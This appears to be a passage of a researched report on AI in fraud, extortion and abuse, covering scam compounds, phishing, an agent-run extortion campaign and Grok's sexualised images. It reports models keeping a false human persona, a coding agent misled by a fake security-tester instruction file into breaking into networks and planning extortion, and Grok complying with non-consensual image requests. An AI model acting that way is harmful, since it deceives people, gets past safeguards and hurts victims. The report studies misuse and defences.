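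The comparison has weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal university jobs. A compound worker has months of practice and is afraid of punishment, but may also be handling 100 other conversations at once, and it is unclear which matters more. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, which removed the difficulty of keeping a stranger's interest. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

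Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a model would give itself away within days. Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials and excuses. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers could say which, so the signs were apparently visible to people who knew to look. Newer models would probably do at least as well as the two in the study.

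The researchers also tested whether the models' own safeguards would expose such a scheme. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to maintain a human persona, then asked each model five simple questions, including "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

They then ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week, through three filters that developers use to catch harmful messages. None of the filters detected the fraud. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified an affectionate joke as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2% of the conversations, also for the wrong reasons, but 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands for money. A message asking how somebody's day went is harmless on its own,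 so a filter that examines one message at a time cannot detect the fraud from it. The researchers suggest examining whole conversations for signs such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. However, the AI provider may never see the investment pitch if the victim moves to another app or a human takes over first.

### AI-written phishing emails

Phishing is easier to study because researchers can count clicks within hours. It is also relevant to the compounds. INTERPOL has information that Eastern European networks sell phishing kits to groups that run scam centres in Southeast Asia.

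*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared emails written by GPT with emails people designed using an expert set of rules called the V-Triad. A follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), added software that searched the internet for information about each participant and used it to personalise the email. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

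| Type of email | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Designed by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The rates are best compared within each column, because even the generic emails performed differently in the two experiments. In 2023, AI alone fell well short of the experts. A year later it matched them, and human help added only two percentage points. For 88% of the participants, the search software found accurate and useful information.

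Criminals who already employ good writers would gain little persuasive power from the software, but they would save labour. An expert must research and write each personal email separately, while the software can do it for a whole list of people. Clicking a link, however, is only the first step towards losing money. In romance baiting, it would be closer to answering a wrong-number text than to making an investment.

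### Whether automation would replace forced labour

Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate the whole fraud eventually. Syndicates would then not need dormitories or guards, and would not lose workers to raids. Their interviewees said this had not happened yet because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. That was in 2024 and 2025, and the cost advantage is unlikely to last if access to capable models keeps getting cheaper.

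For now, AI may be increasing the demand for forced workers. Di Girolamo points out that translation lets syndicates recruit people who speak any language, so more people are worth trafficking. Monitoring software also makes a captive workforce easier to control. In July 2026, well after ChatGPT had become routine in the compounds, the UN migration agency warned of a dramatic increase in the number of people forced to work there. One would expect that number to fall if software were already replacing workers on a large scale, though the increase does not prove that AI caused it.

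Burns Koven found that cryptocurrency payments to romance-baiting scams fall noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, and treats this as evidence of links to East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams still depended on people who take time off for the holiday.

Even if automation reduces forced labour, the fraud could grow. The number of workers now limits how many relationships a compound can maintain. With automation, the limit would instead be the number of senior staff who handle the Sinker stage, and syndicates would have reason to train more of them or to automate that stage too. More people might then lose their savings, even as fewer are held captive. Police would also lose one of their best opportunities to intervene, because a compound that holds hundreds of captives is far easier to find than a rented server.

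### Raids, sanctions and closed accounts

Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, under foreign pressure. The United States has issued 146 sanctions, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026). Marketplace's reporter photographed a compound that its operators had abandoned in January. In August 2026 the Cambodian government announced that no online scam compounds remained in the country. Le found that operators were rebuilding on a smaller scale and regrouping in countries such as Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. The advertisement for a model in Pakistan appeared in a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia.

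After a well-publicised crackdown along Myanmar's border with Thailand in autumn 2025, satellite images similarly showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside Myanmar, at least 13 of which used Starlink satellite internet. Blackburn (2025) reported in *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns* that UNODC had already warned about this pattern in April 2025. Raids can still do a great deal of good by freeing captives, even if the fraud moves elsewhere. INTERPOL's Operation Liberterra III, which targeted human trafficking and migrant smuggling more broadly, identified 4,414 victims and led to more than 3,700 arrests.

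Authorities and companies have also gone after the accounts and services that scammers depend on. Over four days in May 2026, the US Scam Center Strike Force worked with Meta, Google, SpaceX and others to disrupt more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts. Replacing these accounts costs scammers money, but they can buy new ones in bulk. When Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a marketplace where scammers bought services and laundered money, its vendors carried on elsewhere with little interruption.

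AI companies have acted on a much smaller scale, at least where the details are public. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings. Bans may achieve little against a product such as CloudSeven, whose code could connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, so a customer who lost access to one could switch to another. 007TG shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers, but Di Girolamo could not establish the real reason.

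Di Girolamo recommends that AI developers verify customers' identities before letting them build software on their models. This looks more promising than filtering messages, because the messages seem so innocent, and it would hinder companies like KT, whose owners remain hidden. It would do less to stop a worker who pastes messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account over a VPN, a service that hides the user's location. Of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues, 30 described reaching ChatGPT that way.

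## An extortion campaign run with a coding agent

A scam compound needs hundreds of people to keep its conversations going, but one offender apparently ran an extortion campaign with only a coding agent, which writes and runs software. The AI company Anthropic stopped the campaign in July 2025. INTERPOL was probably referring to this case when it warned about agents that carry out entire fraud schemes.

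The agent was Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The offender stole personal and financial records and threatened to publish them, instead of encrypting the victims' files and charging to unlock them, as traditional ransomware gangs do. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a general shift toward this method.

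The main figures are uncertain. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one place, but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the company as saying that the offender "targeted" at least 17 organisations, while in the full report Anthropic describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" that many within a month. The report names no victims and mentions no payments or arrests.

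### The work the agent took over

The agent did much of the technical work. It searched for vulnerable organisations, helped the offender break in, collected passwords and navigated the victims' networks. It also wrote malicious software and revised it when early attempts to get past security products failed.

The agent then went through files from several organisations, among them a defence contractor and a financial institution, and pulled out thousands of individual records, including bank details and medical information. It used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing people who appeared in the files (in one of Anthropic's examples, an organisation's major donors). The ransom notes quoted the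 victim's own finances and staff numbers, made threats based on the regulations in its industry, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

The offender gave the agent a file of instructions, which it consulted in every session. The file listed preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets, and falsely claimed that the offender was a security tester working under contract. Real testers do much of the same work with their clients' permission, which made the story plausible. Anthropic says the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

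### Jobs for accomplices and jobs for one person

Some of this was already for sale. Europol describes small, specialised dark-web markets that sell stolen logins and malicious software, and forums where criminals find tutorials and recruit one another. An offender with some money could have bought a way into several of the 17 organisations. Buying is risky, though, because the markets' operators often disappear with their users' funds and police keep shutting the markets down. Here the agent probably saved the offender money and trouble but provided nothing that couldn't be obtained elsewhere.

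Work inside a network is harder to buy ready-made because every organisation arranges its computers differently, and somebody has to look around, make choices and fix what goes wrong. Judging by the detailed methods in the instruction file, the offender could probably have done this alone for one or two victims. Doing it for 17 in about a month would ordinarily have taken several skilled people. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly said in an interview quoted by OODAloop that one sophisticated actor can now do what might once have required a team of them. Anthropic also claims that AI lets people with few technical skills run complex operations, but this offender is a poor example of that.

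The agent may have mattered most in sorting the stolen data. Nobody sells a ready-made analysis of a particular hospital's files. A lone offender can skim for bank details, but reading the records of many organisations and working out which contract or privacy rule would most alarm each one takes helpers with time and some knowledge of business.

Setting the demands and writing the notes were the tasks the offender could most easily have done without help. Criminals can reuse one threatening letter and guess a price from a victim's published revenue. Anthropic's reconstruction of the instruction file includes a request to communicate in Russian, so the agent may also have replaced a translator. Nobody has published what the victims paid, so we cannot tell whether the agent's demands were better judged than a criminal's guess.

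The most likely marginal effect, then, is that one person could attack more organisations at once and depend less on other criminals. With fewer accomplices, an attacker also has fewer people who might take a share or talk to the police. Wider reviews are consistent with this. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). The security company Sophos (2026) found in July 2026 that AI had so far mainly made attacks faster and had not produced new types of attack.

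### How AI companies look for misuse

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own servers, so they can examine what customers ask for and what the models do. There is too much of this activity for people to read, so it first goes through automated classifiers, programs that score it for signs of a particular kind of misuse. A classifier can score a single request or a longer stretch of an account's history. The longer stretch matters with agents because each step of an intrusion may resemble ordinary computer maintenance.

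Even a good classifier can wrongly flag many innocent customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and extortionists run 100 of them. Its classifier catches 90 of those but also flags 0.1% of the other accounts, or about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts then belongs to an extortionist, and banning them all would lock out thousands of legitimate programmers and security testers.

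Human investigators therefore examine the more serious cases, look for other accounts that the same people control, and follow up tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further warning signs to other companies and the authorities.

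Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this specific kind of activity, and added another new detection method. It also gave partners "technical indicators", which are traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, that help others recognise the same attacker. Companies take similar steps against accounts linked to governments. Anthropic's report does not explain how the company first noticed the offender. Detection came only after a month of attacks, too late for the earlier victims, though the ban may have spared others.

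### What account monitoring misses

After a ban, an offender can open another account or switch to a different company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders rarely keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look innocent. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way once an offender has downloaded it.

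Offenders can also hide behind somebody else's account. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals steal these keys from customers to get free computing power and make their activity appear to come from the keys' owners. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

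The companies know least about accounts that nothing has flagged, so a low number of bans could mean little misuse or poor detection.

### One company as the only witness

Nearly all the public evidence about the 2025 campaign comes from Anthropic. The instruction file, profit plan and ransom note in its report are simulations the company wrote to illustrate the originals. Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners but published none in its account of the case, so other organisations could not use the report to check whether the same offender had attacked them.

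Security specialists raised this problem more loudly in November 2025, when Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* objected that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

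The consultant was hinting at a commercial motive, since a story about a model that can do the work of a criminal team also advertises the model. When Anthropic published its September 2026 report, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to the American radio station WDBO. The company also chooses which cases to publish. It describes the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical of misuse.

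Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. heise online's *Threat report* remarked on how bluntly AI companies sometimes describe the impact of their own products, and said the August 2025 findings were likely to damage AI's reputation. That risk to reputation is some reason to believe the findings, but a weaker one than it would be in most industries, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is capable. Anthropic's September 2026 report offers better support for its claims by including indicators for several cases, among them internet addresses and domain names that outsiders can compare with their own records.

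Security companies have since independently found criminals using agents. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Sophos recovered traces of a gang's work with Cursor, a coding assistant. The gang, which uses ransomware called Aur0ra, gave agents objectives and stolen logins. The agents then explored victims' networks and looked for passwords with little further direction. They gained administrative control of some networks, and three of those victims later appeared on the gang's website for leaked data. People still carried out the initial break-in and released the ransomware. The gang presented its attacks as authorised security tests, much as the 2025 offender had. It used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot as well as Cursor's own.

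Two other firms, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, published analyses of the same gang, but both apparently relied on the same folder left open on the internet, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an agent, the first such case that the security firm Bitdefender had investigated. These firms sell protection, but they worked from evidence that the AI companies didn't control.

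It is therefore reasonable to accept that the 2025 campaign happened and that the agent did the kinds of work Anthropic lists. Klein also claims that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", which is harder to accept because the offender had written extensive instructions in advance.

### Criminal use of agents in 2026

The biggest thefts in Anthropic's 2026 report involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. One attacker claimed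 to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while also extorting them.

Google's investigators described a similarly fast attack, in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents solved technical problems without an operator. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) had reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and the criminal planned to use this one on a large scale. Sophos described AI speeding up familiar methods, and developing a new exploit goes further than that, although Anthropic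 says none of the attacks in its own report depended on an entirely novel technique.

Anthropic finds that criminals still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The 2025 offender, who let the agent help set the ransoms, may have delegated more of the business decisions than many later criminals.

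Police agencies broadly share the companies' view. Europol expects AI to make it easier for criminals to get started, attack more victims and be less directly involved in the crime. INTERPOL (2026) links AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, but that can mean anything from a translated email to an agent inside a network. In a survey by the security firm Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 2026), but victims seldom see attackers' tools.

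Agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, so the usual defences still work against them. After the Aur0ra attacks, Sophos recommended prompt software updates, logins that require more than a password, and close attention to security alerts. But defenders have to react faster. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so responding to an alert the next morning may be too late.

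## Grok and the sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI then owned, had Grok turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, which it posted publicly on X. The users mostly just asked for the images, whereas the extortionist who used Claude Code had to pose as a security tester. Researchers call a sexual image of a person, real or fabricated, a "non-consensual intimate image" if somebody makes or shares it without that person's consent. Nudification apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph look naked, first appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

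### Two weeks on X

Grok has its own account on X. Anyone can mention it in a reply to somebody else's post, and it answers in the same thread, where the original poster and everyone else can see the result. People had used it to undress women in photos long before the scandal. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media on the practice.

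On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply at about the same time. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use increased sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The new feature and Musk's post came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

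Governments reacted within days. According to a Futurism timeline, French prosecutors promised on 2 January to investigate, and India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures. Musk's first public response, the same day, was a laughing emoji. An apology from Grok also circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it and that xAI itself had said nothing. Indonesia suspended access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia ordered temporary restrictions a day later.

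On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to ForkLog. He added that Grok acts only on users' requests and refuses illegal ones. A week earlier the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material, had said that users of a dark-web forum were sharing criminal imagery, including topless pictures of girls. The foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) attributes the claim that Grok made the images to the users, who could have been wrong or lying.

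### How many images Grok made

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

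If the sample was random, the first figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 in either direction. The second figure is based on just 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to Musk of "at least 23,000" images of children, treating the middle of that range as a minimum.

Classification errors could affect the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. The Center used an AI tool to sort the images, although South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that a spokesperson described the sample as manually reviewed. If the tool wrongly added a net 1% of the sample to the sexualised category, the estimated total would be about 46,000 too high. Age is particularly difficult to judge from a picture.

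The definition is also broad. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the Center did not look at the prompts. The three million images therefore include pictures of people Grok invented from a text description and pictures users requested of themselves, so not all of them are non-consensual. But the estimate leaves out images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

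Conger and colleagues used a different method and reached a lower figure. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of the total, or at least 1.8 million in nine days. Earlier that month the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over a single day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is somewhat below Conger and colleagues' average of about 8,300 an hour.

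The number of images of children is less certain. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 Grok images, from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them. After checking by hand the images that seemed to show minors, Bouchaud identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's share. Bouchaud's images mostly came from before the peak and were not a random sample, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. They do suggest that 23,000 is a rough figure, but the finding that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images of women seems secure.

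### What Grok added to existing nudification apps

In 2025, anyone could already get a fake nude from a nudification site, often a more explicit one than Grok would post. To humiliate someone this way, a user had to find a site, upload a photograph, perhaps pay, and then post the result from their own account. With Grok, a user only had to write a one-sentence public request. This was free at first, and Grok posted the picture itself, often directly under the victim's own post.

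Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in Bouchaud's data, 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the author of the original post. These figures include ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Most of the minors Bouchaud found were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request to Grok, to which other users then replied with sexual requests.

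Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than an edited photograph and is usually far more explicit, so the totals do not measure the same harm. But they show how many more people used the tool once it was part of a network they visited every day. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection came from about 8,500 users, so a small group of enthusiasts was not responsible for them.

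Some of these users would have gone to a nudification site if Grok had refused, but most probably would not have, given how suddenly the volume rose. The marginal effect of AI here seems to have come more from access and publication than from the quality of the pictures. A voice clone works only if it deceives the listener, but a picture that shows a woman undressed humiliates her even if the colleagues who see it all know that Grok made it. Labelling the image as AI-made, as EU rules on provenance encourage, therefore does little to reduce the humiliation.

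### The restrictions and the tests that followed

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X first limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but critics objected that X was now charging for the abuse. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

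Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to generate sexual content in private. According to TechSpot, The Verge could still use free accounts to undress real women in images in Britain, one of the countries where the block applied.

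The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the most systematic test, run by nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, usually adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 at the end of the month (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

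ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. Since they use comparable technology, this is strong evidence that Grok's failure was avoidable. Users stated their intention and Grok complied anyway, so it did not need to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones that look the same. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

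Sexualised images continued to appear, though the public flood did not return. In April an NBC News review found that users had shared dozens of new ones on X within a month, according to NewsX. In June WIRED found sexualised AI images of famous women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports. These reviews show that the safeguards still fail, but not how often, since reporters see only what people post publicly and X has made research harder. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its work on the subject, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* adds that the problem there goes well beyond Grok.

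### The people in the pictures

Research on victims predates Grok and mostly covers sexual images of every kind, including real photographs that a former partner shares in revenge. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. The rate was 33% among people under 35 and 38.5% among LGBTQ+ participants. The most common perpetrators are current or former partners. Victims often come to distrust strangers and may change how they behave online. Someone targeted in the replies to her own post might stop posting pictures or leave the network.

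Fake nudes are no longer rare among young people. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. A victim at school usually sees the perpetrator and the people who saw the picture every day, even after the file is deleted. Self-reports miss victims who never learn that a picture exists or will not admit it in a survey.

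The Internet Watch Foundation recorded very rapid growth in a more extreme category, AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse. Its analysts found 3,440 in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Part of the increase may reflect where the analysts looked, and the 2024 count is too small for a percentage increase to be meaningful. But better searching alone can't easily explain a change this large, and video generators improved a great deal in 2025.

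Women in politics are another frequent target. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They concluded that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They found manipulated images online for only eight of the 50, all women, or roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Many of the remaining cases were search results for material that had been removed or might never have existed.

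Such a search result can still harm the politician, since anyone who looks her up may see it. The gateway pages also show that someone expects customers. But "one in six" does not measure the share of women members with a fake nude in circulation.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it called the case a matter of the highest priority, and in October Ofcom (2026) published another update. Separately, in September it told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

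The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December. That is slow, given that hardly anyone disputes that at least some of the images are illegal. Vergnolle points to strong pressure from the US government to relax enforcement.

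French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, Le Monde reported in March. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, according to The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month over images of herself. Later complaints allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out safeguards that are standard in the industry, claims that are still unproven.

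Much of this litigation depends on who made the pictures. X said in January that users who prompt Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That position treats Grok as a tool like Photoshop, but the comparison is weak because Photoshop does not publish its output on a social network and xAI could decide which requests Grok would fulfil. In Britain, users can face prosecution for creating such images, and the company can face fines for failing to police its service.

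### The Take It Down Act and the dispute over fast removal

The main US federal law on such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Britain has also introduced a 48-hour rule, according to Shultz and colleagues, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

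The Act would have been of limited use against the Grok images on X even if the removal duty had already applied. It covers nudity and sexual acts, and most of the public images seem to have shown neither. In the Reuters tests, Grok also produced sexualised pictures without full nudity or explicit sex. Legislators could extend the definition to swimwear, but it would then cover many harmless pictures, and the free-speech objections would become much stronger.

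Those objections are serious even for the present law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued before the Take It Down Act passed that 48 hours is too short to check whether a complaint is true. Platforms risk a penalty for wrongly keeping an image but very little for deleting a lawful one, so deleting is the safer choice. Small platforms may rely on automated filters that also catch journalism, satire or consensual adult material. Unlike US copyright law, which has a similar removal procedure, the Act provides no procedure for the person who posted the material to contest its removal.

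Critics also fear selective enforcement of the law, which is reasonable because the president has considerable influence over the Federal Trade Commission. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims and had long campaigned for a federal criminal law, opposed the removal provision as too easy to misuse.

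Supporters reply that delay causes the damage, since other people can copy an image many times before a careful review is finished. The Grok case supports them. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, and some images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. Supporters also note that a request must be signed, identify the image and include a statement of good faith. They consider wrongly leaving an image up to be the worse mistake, because a platform can restore a deleted photograph but cannot make people forget one they have seen.

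This last argument seems right for most private individuals but weaker for news about powerful people, where a delay of a few days can also do lasting harm. Penalties for knowingly false requests and a quick appeals process would address much of the objection without leaving the images online longer.

Removal is also limited because it deals with one image at a time, after the victim has found it. At the average rate the Center estimated, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more sexualised images within a single 48-hour removal deadline. xAI ended the flood of images by changing Grok, under pressure from governments and the public.

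### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union has now tried to act at that earlier stage. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, produce realistic images, video or audio exposing that person's intimate parts or depicting them in sexual activity. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

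The ban still allows image generators that somebody could misuse, provided they have adequate technical safeguards, such as refusal training and output checks. The Commission has not settled what counts as adequate and is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It is also doubtful whether the ban's wording about intimate parts covers a picture of someone in a bikini, which was the typical request in the Grok case.

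Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the first day of the EU's ban, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). When they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites, eight removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a tick box confirming that the user had consent. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, and the only one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law.

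A test on the first day is weak evidence of what the ban will achieve in a year, but it does show that the sites' operators felt no need to comply in advance. A fine based on turnover is unlikely to deter an anonymous operator outside the EU. The companies these operators depend on are easier to reach. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and impose legal duties on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They also want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which requires no website, app store or payment provider.

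## Faked recordings before a vote in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Canada

Unlike a fake nude, a faked recording of a politician usually does harm only if people believe it, but they may need to believe it only until the polls close. Recordings released two days before votes in Slovakia in 2023 and New Hampshire in 2024 became the standard examples. A study of Canada's 2025 election measured how common AI-made images were in online debate and how many views they drew.

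### The audio clip in Slovakia

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. The main rivals were Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and the pro-Western Progressive Slovakia, led by Michal Šimečka. On 28 September a clip appeared of a conversation that never took place, in which Šimečka seemed to talk to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the election. The clip had a still picture of the two, subtitles and poor-quality sound.

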